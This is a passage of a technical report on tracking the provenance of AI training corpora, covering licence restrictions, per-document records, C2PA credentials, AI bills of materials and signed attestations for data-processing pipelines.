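|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset licence forbids commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source has a non-commercial restriction | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| Sources are restricted, though the dataset's licence is permissive or missing | 79% | 55% | 65% |

The middle row may overstate how much data is restricted, since a single restricted source appears to be enough for a dataset's whole volume to count. The text datasets were again for fine-tuning, and their restrictions often came from OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models. About 70% of the speech and video came from YouTube, whose terms forbid outsiders to crawl the site even when the uploader chose a permissive licence. A video's record therefore needs both the uploader's licence and the platform's terms.

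Restrictions on training data can come from sources several steps back. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) manually traced the datasets, websites and models that contributed to 15 families of AI models, some of them nine steps back. The map for *Olmo 3* has 681 items and 1,357 links. Not all of these supplied training text, because the maps include tests and models that only filtered or rated data. Still, a developer who copies only the licence of each dataset they download may miss earlier restrictions, such as the terms of a model that wrote some of the text.

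### Datasets, domains or documents

How much detail to record depends on who will ask questions about the corpus. To recall a dataset, as LAION did in 2023, a developer needs to know which models used which version. One entry per dataset is enough for this if the entry identifies the dataset. Stalnaker and colleagues found 34,159 cases where a model's page named a training dataset that they could not match to anything public on Hugging Face. Some names were probably typos, and some datasets had probably moved or become private. Hugging Face gives every dataset a permanent identifier, but the researchers never saw a developer use one to refer to a dataset or model that the developer had built on.

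Each dataset in a bundle also needs its own entry. Longpre and colleagues found that 75% more text tokens counted as commercially licensed when they judged datasets individually rather than as whole collections. Most collections don't show which licence covers which part, so a cautious developer has to exclude the whole collection, including the data they could have used.

A newspaper publisher will want to know how many of its pages are in the corpus, when the crawler took them and what its robots.txt file allowed at the time. A developer that keeps an entry for each web domain can answer these questions and remove the publisher's site in one step. Domain entries will miss copies of the publisher's articles on other sites, however. They also work badly for sites that host many people's writing, because an entry for a blogging platform shows the platform's rules but nothing about the bloggers.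 In their study of consent, Longpre and colleagues estimated that 28% to 40% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites consisting mainly of users' content, again with wide margins of error.

A developer can tell an author whether a particular story is in the corpus only by keeping an entry for every document. Each entry should include the addresses of any deleted duplicates, because the author may know only one of those addresses. Recording at the document level is best if storage allows, because a developer can add up the entries to get totals for each domain and dataset but can't recover the entries from the totals.

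### What FineWeb and Dolma keep

The published version of FineWeb records the origin of each document fairly well. Each document comes with its web address, crawl date, crawl snapshot and Common Crawl identifier, as well as the path of the archive file that holds the original response. Anyone can therefore fetch the full page and see what extraction removed. The dataset has no field for the page's licence or the site's robots.txt rules. FineWeb has an open licence, ODC-By, but it covers only the collection, and the rights in each page remain with their owners.

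Dolma 3 combines web pages with code, scientific papers and other material, so no single set of fields suits every document. The Allen Institute for AI's format for its Dolma corpora requires only an identifier, the text and the name of the source. The dates of acquisition and creation and any further metadata are optional, so a document's entry may contain anything from a full crawl record to little more than the name of another dataset.

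In both cases, each record covers a whole document and gives it one address and one date. That doesn't work well for a page that several people own.

### One page with three owners

Suppose a crawler downloads a local newspaper's report of a flood. A staff reporter wrote the article, a reader added a comment describing the damage, and the photograph is credited to a picture agency. The footer has a copyright notice in the newspaper's name.

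The record should have one entry for the page, with the address, time, hash, crawler, robots.txt file and place in the archive. Three more entries would describe the page's parts, each linked to the page's entry.

| Part | Likely owner | Evidence to save | What probably remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | The newspaper | Byline, footer notice and terms of service | Whether the reporter's contract left the reporter any rights |
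| Comment | The reader | A label marking it as user-written, its position on the page and the site's terms for comments | Whether those terms let the newspaper license the comment to others |
| Photograph | The agency | The image's own address and hash, the credit line and any copyright data inside the file | What the agency allowed the newspaper to do with it |

The footer notice is accurate for the article but probably not for the photograph or the comment. Agencies commonly license photographs for publication without selling them, and websites' terms commonly let the site display readers' comments while the readers keep their copyright. If the developer copied the footer into a single "owner" field, the record would probably be wrong about both. The label on the comment also helps a developer looking for poisoned text.

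The photograph needs the most care. Newspapers often keep photographs on a separate server, and a robots.txt file applies only to the server it is on, so the rules for the article may not cover the photograph. Resizing software often strips the copyright data from image files, leaving the credit line on the page as the only evidence of who owns the photograph. A text-only corpus would leave out the photograph but might keep its caption and credit. The entry should state that the developer never collected the photograph itself.

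If the newspaper blocks AI crawlers a month later, the saved robots.txt file will show that the crawler had permission when it collected the article. The developer can also use the record to find the article, though whether to remove it is a question of law and policy. If the agency objects to the use of its pictures, the developer can search for the agency's name, remove the photograph and keep the article.

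## Using C2PA Content Credentials for source files and datasets

The agency's flood photograph would be easier to trace if the file itself contained a signed history, which C2PA Content Credentials can supply. A corpus builder could read the credentials that photographers and publishers attached to their files, or sign a credential for the finished dataset. Reading credentials works only if other people have signed their work, but the builder can sign the dataset without anyone else's help.

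### The parts of a manifest

The technical name for a credential is a manifest. In version 2.3 of the specification, C2PA (2026) describes three main parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took it or what edits someone made. The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The signature covers the claim, so a change to any assertion shows up when someone checks it. If the agency's photographer used a camera that supports C2PA, the manifest might contain the following:

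| Part | Flood photograph |
|---|---|
| Assertions | Camera model, time, location and a thumbnail |
| Hard binding (also an assertion) | SHA-256 hash of the image data |
| Claim | List of these assertions and their hashes |
| Signature | Made with a private key stored in the camera |
| Ingredient (added after an edit) | Reference from the agency's cropped version to the original |

Ingredients are the files used to make another file. An ingredient can be the file's parent, as here, or one of several components, such as a clip in a video. It can also be an input to an AI model, such as a prompt.

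The hard binding fails if anyone resizes or recompresses the picture, so C2PA also allows a soft binding, which is either a fuzzy fingerprint of the picture or an invisible watermark. Someone who finds a copy without its manifest can use the soft binding to search an online repository for it.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows which key signed the manifest and that nothing it covers has changed since, but not that the content is true. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, the main signature has come from hardware or software, and a publisher who wants to be named adds a separately signed identity assertion. *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025), a presentation by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news publishers, gives the example of a Sony camera providing the main signature and the New York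 Times signing the identity assertion. A developer who wants to know whom to ask for permission needs the identity assertion, which many files will lack.

A legitimate signer can sign a misleading statement, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes. For example, a photographer could stage a flood and sign the picture with a genuine camera. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. A signature also doesn't make a file lawful or harmless to train on, since anyone with a certificate could validly sign a scan of a pirated novel.

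### How many files have credentials

The best recent figures come from IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news sites. On 1 November 2026 it checked 7,350 images from 477 publishers in 122 countries and found C2PA manifests in 0.54%, or about 40 images. The survey takes only the lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the web. But news sites have probably adopted C2PA more widely than most other sites, given its roots in journalism.

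Few of the manifests IPTC found came from photographers. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) breaks down an earlier run, in July, which found 15 manifests among 6,845 images. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any. For now, credentials may help a corpus builder more with spotting AI-generated pictures than with finding the owners of real ones. They can't help with most older pictures, since the first consumer camera with built-in support, a Leica, went on sale only in October 2023.

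Low adoption is only a partial explanation because websites also remove metadata. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images in IPTC's survey had no embedded metadata of any kind. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) acknowledges that a crawler with access only to the published image can't easily determine whether a website stripped the metadata or nobody ever added it.

The Washington Post (2025) uploaded an AI-generated video with a credential to eight major social media platforms, and all eight removed the credential. Only YouTube added a warning, which was in the video's description. Platforms can also read a credential and show users a label, but they don't do this reliably. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a reporter posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%,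 while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The companies whose tools generated the images were partly at fault, since Meta's own generator didn't seem to attach Content Credentials.

Soft bindings could recover some of the lost manifests, but only where the creator had stored a copy in a repository. C2PA also recommends that a person review any match found by fingerprint, which is reasonable when a journalist is checking one picture but unworkable for a dataset of five billion. Corpus builders can avoid losing more manifests by checking and saving each one before they resize the picture.

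### Revoked certificates and conflicting tools

A signature is only as trustworthy as the certificate that links the signer's key to a name. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analyses versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification and concludes that C2PA does not yet meet its own security goals. In its clearest example, Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes revocation checks optional to protect users' privacy.

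The researchers also changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature. The phone leaves location data outside the hash so that people can remove it later, which may matter if the location would endanger someone. An unaltered image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later. Under C2PA, a signature with a trusted timestamp should remain checkable indefinitely. However, the timestamp is optional, and Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker could replace one undetected.

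According to Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* (2026), only products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme can now produce signatures that validate as trusted. Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine source code.

For now, these weaknesses matter less for a training corpus than for a court case, because an attacker has little reason to forge a credential when corpus builders accept millions of images without one. Attackers would have more reason to forge credentials if builders began to favour signed images. A builder who reads credentials should save the result of each check with the date, the tool and its version, and look up revocations separately.

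### Permission to train

A manifest can also record the creator's wishes about AI use. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) defines entries for four uses: data mining, feeding the file to a trained model, training generative models, and training other models. Each entry has the value "allowed", "notAllowed" or "constrained". The photographer could therefore let developers train a flood detector on the picture but not an image generator. The assertion began as part of C2PA's specification and moved to the separate working group in 2024.

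"Constrained" means that permission has conditions, which the creator can explain in free text. In the draft's humorous example, a file "may only be mined on days whose names end in 'y'". A crawler processing millions of files can't be expected to interpret conditions like this. Under the draft's sensible default, developers treat "constrained" as "notAllowed" unless they learn more.

The assertion cannot technically prevent anyone from training on the file, and any legal force has to come from elsewhere, such as the EU's rules on machine-readable opt-outs. It also applies only to the file that carries it, so a copy without the manifest has no opt-out. The assertion is mainly useful as evidence, because a manifest saved by the developer can settle later disputes about what the creator asked for.

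IPTC's *CAWG Training and Data Mining Assertion* lists only one publisher out of 502 that uses the assertion, and that publisher is IPTC itself. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21, or just 4.2%, that state their wishes about AI through a newer addition to robots.txt, which means adding a line to a text file and is much easier than signing every picture.

A registry can keep a creator's choice about AI training even when a website strips the metadata from the file. *DECORAIT* (Balan, Black and colleagues, 2023) presents a prototype that combines C2PA with visual fingerprints and a distributed ledger, a shared database that no single organisation controls. Creators register whether they opt in or out, and a developer looks up each image before using it. In a demonstration on the project page, the researchers excluded opted-out images and specialised an image generator on three opted-in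 pictures of a car. They then divided the credit for a generated image among the creators and paid them using payment details found through the C2PA manifests.

The consent part of this looks more practical than the payment part. Payment requires dividing credit, a form of attribution that is far easier for three pictures than for the billions behind a general-purpose model. The consent part still depends on developers choosing to consult the registry, and a fingerprint can identify a picture but can't show that the person who registered it owns it. Other registries take a similar approach. TDM·AI, for example, attaches opt-outs to a standard fingerprint because metadata gets lost, as its team explained in a WIPO talk.

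### Plain text

C2PA started with media files, which have room for embedded metadata. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists common image, video and audio formats as well as PDF and Office documents. C2PA added support for plain text, the main part of a language model's corpus, only in version 2.3, released in January 2026. The method stores the manifest in variation selectors, invisible Unicode characters that normally change how the preceding character looks.

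A credential embedded in text as invisible characters is unlikely to survive the making of a corpus. Cleaning software may delete the characters, and if it leaves them in, the model will train on long runs of meaningless symbols. Extracting the text also breaks the hard binding. A corpus builder would have to check the credential on the original file and store it in a separate record linked to the cleaned text. IPTC's survey covers only images, so it doesn't show how many text files have credentials.

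### Signing the dataset

Low adoption and stripping matter much less when the corpus builder signs the credentials. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains how to do this. The latest edition appears to be version 2.2, though the core specification reached 2.4 in April 2026. A single-file dataset needs only one manifest with the file's hash. For a larger dataset, a top-level manifest lists the files as ingredients, and images among them can keep their own credentials. The guidance treats text and binary datasets as unable to hold a manifest, so the builder puts the manifest in a separate "sidecar" file.

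Two assertions connect the sidecar to the data. The asset reference gives the address where the files are stored. The collection data hash lists each file with its hash, so a user can hash a downloaded copy and compare the results.

According to the guidance, a language model's training set may contain trillions of assets, but its worked example has only three videos, one in each of the training, test and evaluation partitions. Another example, for a model that finds brain tumours in scans, shows the same hash for the dataset and both of the model's files, so the hashes must be placeholders. Neither example shows whether the method works at scale.

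Listing every document would probably be awkward. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes alone would fill about 310 gigabytes for the 9.7 billion documents in the *Olmo 3* web pool, and 32 terabytes for a trillion documents. Web addresses would add more. Signing files that each contain many documents avoids the problem. If a developer stored a 44-terabyte corpus in two-gigabyte files, the list would have only 22,000 entries. Each file could hold the web address and capture date beside every document, as FineWeb's files do, and the file's hash would protect those details too.

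However, the developer would have to hand over the whole two-gigabyte file to prove that it contains a particular document. C2PA allows custom assertions, so the developer could add the root of a Merkle tree built from the individual documents. The developer could then give an author a proof of about a kilobyte, and the manifest would stay small.

C2PA presents dataset credentials partly as a defence against poisoning. Developers who download a copy of a dataset can use them to check whether anyone has changed it since the builder signed it. But the credentials, like the hashes they contain, can't detect poison that was already in the data when it was signed.

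### Datasets as ingredients of models

A model can have a manifest too, with its training dataset as an ingredient. For a fine-tuned model, the guidance calls for both the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as ingredients. The same applies to an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour and works only with that model. Developers can also sign checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, listing the previous checkpoint and the training data as ingredients of each one. Atlas, a research system for recording the steps of training, stores its records in C2PA format.

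Such manifests would have only partly helped to find the models trained on LAION-5B, because the references point only from each model to its data. An investigator would have had to collect and search the manifests of all the models, and would still have missed any model whose developer published no manifest or left the dataset out of it.

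## Writing a bill of materials for a corpus

A signed manifest can show which files are in a dataset, but someone deciding whether to use the dataset also wants to know what it contains, how sensitive it is and what its licence allows. A bill of materials has standard fields for these details, in a format many security teams already use for software.

### The G7's list of elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, in which the seven countries' cybersecurity agencies work together, published *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. It lists 50 elements in seven clusters. The metadata cluster describes the bill of materials itself, including its author, version and signature. The other six cover the AI system as a whole and its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance.

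The document that sets out the list says its elements are not mandatory, although the French agency ANSSI calls them "minimum requirements" in its announcement, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, object that a list nobody has to follow can hardly serve as a minimum. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), thinks the list may still become important if customers write it into contracts and security questionnaires. The working group also warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself, and that companies need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

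Ten of the elements describe datasets. The table compares them with the nearest fields in version 3.0.1 of SPDX (2024), one of the two main file formats for SBOMs.

| Element | What the G7 agencies suggest recording | Nearest fields in SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The creator's name for the dataset | Name (required) |
| Description | Main use, such as pretraining or evaluation, and whether the dataset is public | Intended use and availability (optional) |
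| Content | Subject matter, file structure and medium | Dataset type (required) |
| Identifier | A web address or other unique reference | Identifier and download location (required) |
| Hash | A hash of the dataset file | Integrity check (optional) |
| Provenance | Sources, creator, collection method, processing and labelling; for synthetic data, how someone generated it | One originator (required); collection and preprocessing, as text (optional) |
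| Statistical properties | Measures such as mean, variance and skewness, where relevant | Size, noise and known biases (optional) |
| Sensitivity | Whether the dataset includes personal, copyrighted, medical, financial or national security data | Confidentiality level and presence of sensitive personal data (optional) |
| Dependency relationship | Software used to make and maintain the dataset, and any dataset it largely derives from | Links to other entries (optional) |
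| Licence | Type of licence, with a link | One declared and one concluded licence (required) |

The G7 list includes a version, a date and a hash algorithm for each model but not for each dataset. SPDX does require a dataset's build and release dates, but the version is optional. Friedman and Leiserson include a version or date in their shorter list of basics.

### Ordinary SBOMs and CycloneDX

The G7 agencies intend their list to supplement an ordinary SBOM. The current guidance for ordinary SBOMs is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in July with 17 partner organisations. It lists 17 fields, of which nine describe the SBOM itself and eight describe each component: name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, dependencies, hash and hash algorithm.

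An ordinary SBOM could omit a corpus, because CISA lets authors leave out files that aren't code. Its definition of a hash also covers only executable files. But CISA also says that authors should state whether a missing value is unknown to them or withheld, and this rule would be very useful for datasets. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest AI developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so the fields for its origin will often be empty. They would keep those fields anyway and have developers mark the missing values.

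CycloneDX, the other main file format, treats a dataset as a component of type "data", which the model's entry refers to. The example in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* is a text-to-speech model. Its training data is listed with a name, a publisher, an address and the classification "public", but no hash or licence, and the version is "SNAPSHOT". A customer could learn that the training data exists, but couldn't check whether the files at that address are the ones the developer used.

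SPDX is stricter about licences. The declared licence is the one found in the dataset itself, and the concluded licence is the one the SBOM's author believes applies after looking at all the evidence. If they differ, the author should explain why. For Books3, a collection of pirated books that circulated under the MIT licence, a careful developer could record MIT as the declared licence and explain next to the concluded licence that the books' rights holders had never agreed to MIT terms.

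### A worked example

Suppose a developer builds a small corpus from three datasets. One contains filtered pages from Common Crawl's April 2024 snapshot. Another is the licensed archive of an imaginary newspaper, the Northport Herald. The last consists of exercises that a language model wrote using the Herald's articles. The developer could fill in the ten elements as follows:

| Element | Web pages | News archive | Synthetic exercises |
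|---|---|---|---|
| Name | English web text from CC-MAIN-2024-18 | Northport Herald archive | Herald exercises |
| Description | Pretraining; public source | Pretraining; private | Pretraining; private |
| Content | Pages on all subjects, as JSON text | 2 million news articles, as XML text | 5 million questions with answers, as JSON text |
| Identifier | Internal reference and address of the snapshot | Publisher's delivery number | Internal reference |
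| Hash | Merkle root of the filtered documents | SHA-256 hash of the delivered file | SHA-256 hash of the output file |
| Provenance | Common Crawl collected the pages; the developer extracted, filtered and deduplicated the text | The publisher delivered the file under contract in March 2026 | A named model wrote the exercises in June 2026; the developer kept the prompts |
| Statistical properties | Documents and tokens, by language and domain | Articles by year and section | Number and average length of exercises |
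| Sensitivity | Personal data and copyrighted text | Copyrighted text, and personal data about people in the news | May repeat personal data or copyrighted text from the Herald |
| Dependency relationship | The snapshot; extraction and filtering software | Conversion software | The Herald archive; the model that wrote the exercises |
| Licence | No single answer | Contract that allows training until 2029 | The model's terms of use; the Herald's contract may also apply |

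The most valuable cell may be the one linking the exercises to the Herald archive. If the newspaper retracts an article or the contract ends, the developer can see that the exercises may need attention too. The G7 document makes this link easy to miss because it defines the dependency element mainly as a list of software. The definition also mentions datasets derived from other datasets, but all the examples are software, so a developer who relied on them would list the filtering tool and leave out the Herald archive.

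The statistical element also needs some interpretation, because mean, variance and skewness suit a table of numbers better than text. The example uses counts instead.

### Where the form breaks down

The G7 document gives the example of a hash "over the dataset file", which suits the Herald archive because it is a single file that never changes. But the web text's hash changes whenever the developer removes a page at its owner's request. It may also change if the developer compresses the files differently, depending on how the hash is computed. The developer therefore needs a new entry for each version, with a date, a list of changes and instructions for computing the hash, and should keep linking models trained on the old version to the old entry. If the hash is a Merkle root, the developer can compare the document hashes behind two roots to see which documents changed.

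The licence element is harder to fill in, because the web pages have millions of owners. SPDX allows exactly one declared and one concluded licence entry per dataset. An entry can join several licences with "AND" and "OR", but joining millions would be impractical, and most pages have no licence to list. The value "none" means the author looked and found no licence, which would be wrong for the pages that have one. The remaining option is "no assertion", which can mean the author couldn't decide, didn't try or chose not to say. A customer can't tell which unless the author explains in the optional comment field.

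The developer could split the web text into three datasets: pages with a Creative Commons notice, pages where a search found no licence, and pages that nobody checked. Each dataset would then have a fairly accurate licence entry, though a notice can still be wrong.

Provenance is the most important element for tracking origins, and also the vaguest. The G7 list puts sources, creator, collection method and every processing step into one element, without specifying a structure. In SPDX, developers describe how they collected the data in free text. One developer might write three pages and another "publicly available web data", and both would have filled in the field. Software can't reliably search such descriptions for, say, pages crawled from a newspaper after the newspaper blocked AI companies. Friedman and Leiserson consider origin, lineage and processing history important but think they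 need more work before anyone can standardise them.

Developers needn't wait for that work. The provenance element could link to a separate table, with a row for each document, and include the table's hash. Each row would hold the address, capture time, robots.txt rules and licence evidence from the crawl. The SBOM would then be short enough for a security team to read, and anyone with access to the table could search it for a particular page.

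### Signed links between entries

In an ordinary SBOM, a model's entry may name its training data without proof that the model was trained on it. *TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), by Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, proposes signing each entry and the links between entries.

In the example, the developer would sign a record for each of the three datasets, including its hash, location and licence. A "data pack" would group the three records. The record of the trained system would refer to the data pack and the training code, and the record of the finished model's weights would refer back to the system's configuration. Someone who receives the weights could follow these references to the Herald archive, checking each hash. If the archive no longer matched its hash, everything that depends on it would be in doubt. Warnings about software could follow the same links, so that a flaw found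 in the training code would be flagged for every model trained with it.

TAIBOM, like C2PA's dataset credentials, only reveals changes made after signing, though Safronov and colleagues present it as a way to detect poisoned data. SPDX 3.0.1 has 13 fields just for datasets, so their statement that SPDX has no dedicated schema for datasets is out of date. Their stronger point is that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX uses cryptography to link a dataset to the model trained on it.

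They leave open how to withdraw a signed statement after a dataset turns out to be poisoned, which is a serious gap because the same links that spread confidence in a good dataset would spread it in a bad one. For datasets of a petabyte or more, they suggest signing hashes of only a sample of the data. A random sample of 1% of blocks would have a 92% chance of revealing changes scattered over 250 blocks, but only a 1% chance if the attacker put all the changes in one block. An attacker who knew which blocks were in the sample could avoid them. One signature on a Merkle root would cover every block, but computing the root would require reading the whole dataset once.

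### How accurate SBOMs are

An SBOM has to be complete as well as correct, because people also draw conclusions from what it doesn't list. CISA wants customers to be able to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the faulty component isn't listed. It says better tools have improved SBOMs so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data, but it cites no study for this.

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that SBOM generators often produce different results for the same software, because they read files and work out dependencies differently. When two tools disagree about whether a program contains a component, one of them is wrong. CISA suggests checking for missing components with tools that analyse the finished program, but its minimum elements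 don't include measures of accuracy or completeness.

There is less evidence about SBOMs for AI. Radanliev and colleagues built a tool that generates them automatically and tested it on a model for predicting cancer outcomes in a simulated secure research environment. They report that 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct and that it reduced manual oversight by 63%. The first figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the tool missed. We can also learn little about pretraining corpora from the experiment, since the model was small and trained on medical data, and the vulnerabilities were in software.

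Few models on Hugging Face declare their training datasets, so a tool that filled in SBOMs from the site's model pages would leave most dataset entries blank. With ordinary software, such a tool can often inspect the program itself and find components the developer forgot to mention, but a trained model contains no list of its training data, so the tool depends on the developer's account.

### A database of flawed datasets

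SBOMs are useful in software largely because people can compare them with databases of known flaws. When a researcher reports a flaw in a library, a database lists the affected versions under a standard number. A company's software can then search its SBOMs for the identifiers of those versions and automatically find every product that contains one. The product's supplier may then state in VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format whether the flaw affects the product. It may not if, for example, the product never runs the faulty code.

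A similar database for datasets could include LAION-5B, whose entry might look like this beside the one for Log4j:

| | Log4j | LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | Certain releases of the library | The original release of the dataset |
| Flaw | Attackers can run their own code | Links to child sexual abuse images |
| What to look for in an SBOM | The library and its version | The dataset and its version, or any dataset derived from it |
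| Remedy | Install a corrected version | Use Re-LAION-5B, and retrain or withdraw existing models |

Other entries could cover Books3, with its false licence, and image lists that include lapsed domains. Tampered copies of good datasets would be the easiest to find, because a hash can show that a dataset is identical to one known to be compromised, as Friedman and Leiserson suggest. But removing even one document from the tampered copy would change its hash, so the database would also need to record each dataset's lineage. The G7 list has an element for linking to vulnerability databases, but it covers models and systems, not datasets.

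The idea works less well for the web pages in the worked example. Most problems in a Common Crawl snapshot concern a few pages out of billions. If the database listed the whole snapshot as flawed, the warning would apply to every corpus made from it, including those whose developers had filtered out the bad pages. The database would have to list individual pages, perhaps as fingerprints so that nobody could use it to find illegal material. A developer could then publish the equivalent of a VEX statement, confirming that the pages are not in the corpus, but would need a record of every document to do so. The G7 list doesn't include such a record.

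Someone would also have to report the flaws. A software maintainer who confirms a flaw can usually release a fix and keep their users, but an AI developer who confirms that a corpus contains pirated books risks a lawsuit. Most reports would therefore probably come from outside researchers, who can examine only the datasets that developers make public.

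## Signing each processing step from crawl to training run

A bill of materials lists what went into a corpus, but customers have to take the developer's word that the listed filters ran on the listed pages. A developer could offer better evidence by adapting the build attestations that software companies use and signing a record of each step, from the crawl to the files the training run reads.

### How software developers sign a build

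The usual arrangement combines in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes an in-toto statement as consisting of one or more subjects (the files the statement is about), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself). A project's owner can also set a policy on who must carry out each step and in what order, which exposes skipped steps and unexpected signers.

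SLSA specifies what a statement about a build should contain. Its current version, 1.2, defines three levels of assurance for builds:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The build platform records how it made the package, though the record may be unsigned and incomplete | Against honest mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted platform writes and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
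| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the code it runs | Against tampering during the build |

Sigstore supplies the signatures and records them in its public log, Rekor.

An attack in May 2026 showed why the isolation at level 3 matters. Attackers compromised 84 package files from TanStack, a family of web development tools, and their worm spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. They had taken a login token from a build machine's memory and used it to sign through Sigstore, so the malicious packages had valid attestations. Several reports described these as level 3 attestations, but according to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the build platform did not meet that level's isolation requirements. Anyone verifying a package therefore needs to check whether the signature is valid, which platform signed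 the record, and how well that platform protects its keys.

### The same record for a data pipeline

The analogy between training a model and building software also works one stage earlier, with each processing step as a build whose product is a dataset. Google (2023) recommended SLSA for machine learning but admitted that it needed more work on describing datasets. For a step that filters web pages, the main fields of SLSA's build record would correspond as follows:

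| Field | Software build | Filtering step |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The build service | The computing cluster that ran the filter |
| Build type | The standard process for this kind of build | The standard process for filtering web text |
| External parameters | Repository and branch | Languages, length limits and quality threshold |
| Resolved dependencies | Exact version of the source code, and packages | Hashes of the input documents, filter code, quality classifier and blocklist |
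| Subject | The finished package | Hash of the surviving documents |
| By-products | Build log | List of rejected documents, with reasons |

SLSA requires users to verify the external parameters, because whoever starts the job can set them. Verifying them is just as important for data, since the choice of filtering rules can almost triple the size of a corpus.

The dependencies need a stricter rule than SLSA provides. Up to level 3, SLSA requires only a "best effort" to list them all, and *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) notes that dependency information is often wrong. A copyright holder would worry about an unlisted input. A developer could prevent most omissions by cutting off a job's network access and letting it read only the listed inputs. SLSA's first draft had a fourth level with a similar requirement, which may return in a future version.

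A SLSA level also covers only one build, so each dataset needs its own level. A developer could filter a corpus on a level 3 platform even if half the corpus came from a dataset with no records.

AI datasets and models are often derived from several parents. SLSA seems able to represent this, because it defines a build as turning a set of inputs into a set of outputs, although Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA can represent only transformations with a single parent. The main difficulty is that the record doesn't show which output came from which input. If a filter reads 22,000 files and writes 9,000, a signed list of both does not help anyone trace a single article. The developer can solve this by adding a lineage table, with a row linking each output document to its inputs, and putting the table's hash in the signed statement, so that one signature can cover billions of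 rows.

### One newspaper article, five steps

Suppose a crawler has saved a local newspaper's report of a flood, along with a hash of the raw response. Each later step would add a signed statement:

| Step | What the statement must include | What happened to the flood report |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Software, version and settings; hashes of the page and the extracted text | The software removed the footer with the copyright notice and kept a reader's comment |
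| Filtering | Rules, thresholds and classifier version; reason for each rejection | It passed every rule |
| Deduplication | Matching method, rule for choosing a survivor, and every member of each cluster | The pipeline kept a scraper's copy and deleted the newspaper's page and ten others |
| Mixing | Share of each source, random seed, and number of times each document appears | The surviving copy appears twice |
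| Tokenising | Tokeniser version, window length, and where each document starts and ends | The text shares one of its windows with a recipe |

The input hash at each step must equal the output hash of the step before, so a mismatch shows that someone changed or swapped the data in between. An investigator can also work backwards from a training window to the original crawl.

The mixing record matters because a document can pass every filter and still never reach the model. Even the tokenising record shows only what was available for training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) makes the same distinction and relies on separate proofs about the training run to show which batches the model used.

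Several of these steps give the same output every time, so an auditor can rerun them and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking as much of the pipeline as possible this way and relying on attestations only for the training itself. The auditor can rerun a step on just a sample of files. If someone had tampered with 1% of a corpus's 22,000 files, rerunning extraction on 300 random files would have about a 95% chance of including a tampered one. Sampling works less well for deduplication, which compares documents across the whole corpus, and for quality classifiers running on GPUs, where rounding differences can change the result for a borderline document.

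Someone also has to check the statements before using the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that allows, quarantines or blocks each dataset or model depending on the evidence provided for it. It also proposes that developers sign statements about the datasets, sampling policy, code, software environment and settings of every training run. It is a position paper, so there are no results yet.

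### One surviving copy, many sources

Deduplication needs the most detailed record because it can delete a newspaper's flood report and keep a scraper's copy, which comes with the scraper's address and robots.txt rules instead of the newspaper's. The developer should therefore keep the address, capture time and hash of every page in a cluster of duplicates, and the random seed if the pipeline randomly chose which page to keep. It should also record which pairs of pages matched, because the owner of a deleted page may want to know how closely it resembled the copy the pipeline kept.

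Keeping a full record takes a lot of space but is feasible. For *CuraWeb*, the record would need entries for 143.5 billion deleted exact copies. At 32 bytes each, their hashes would take up 4.6 terabytes, not counting addresses or dates.

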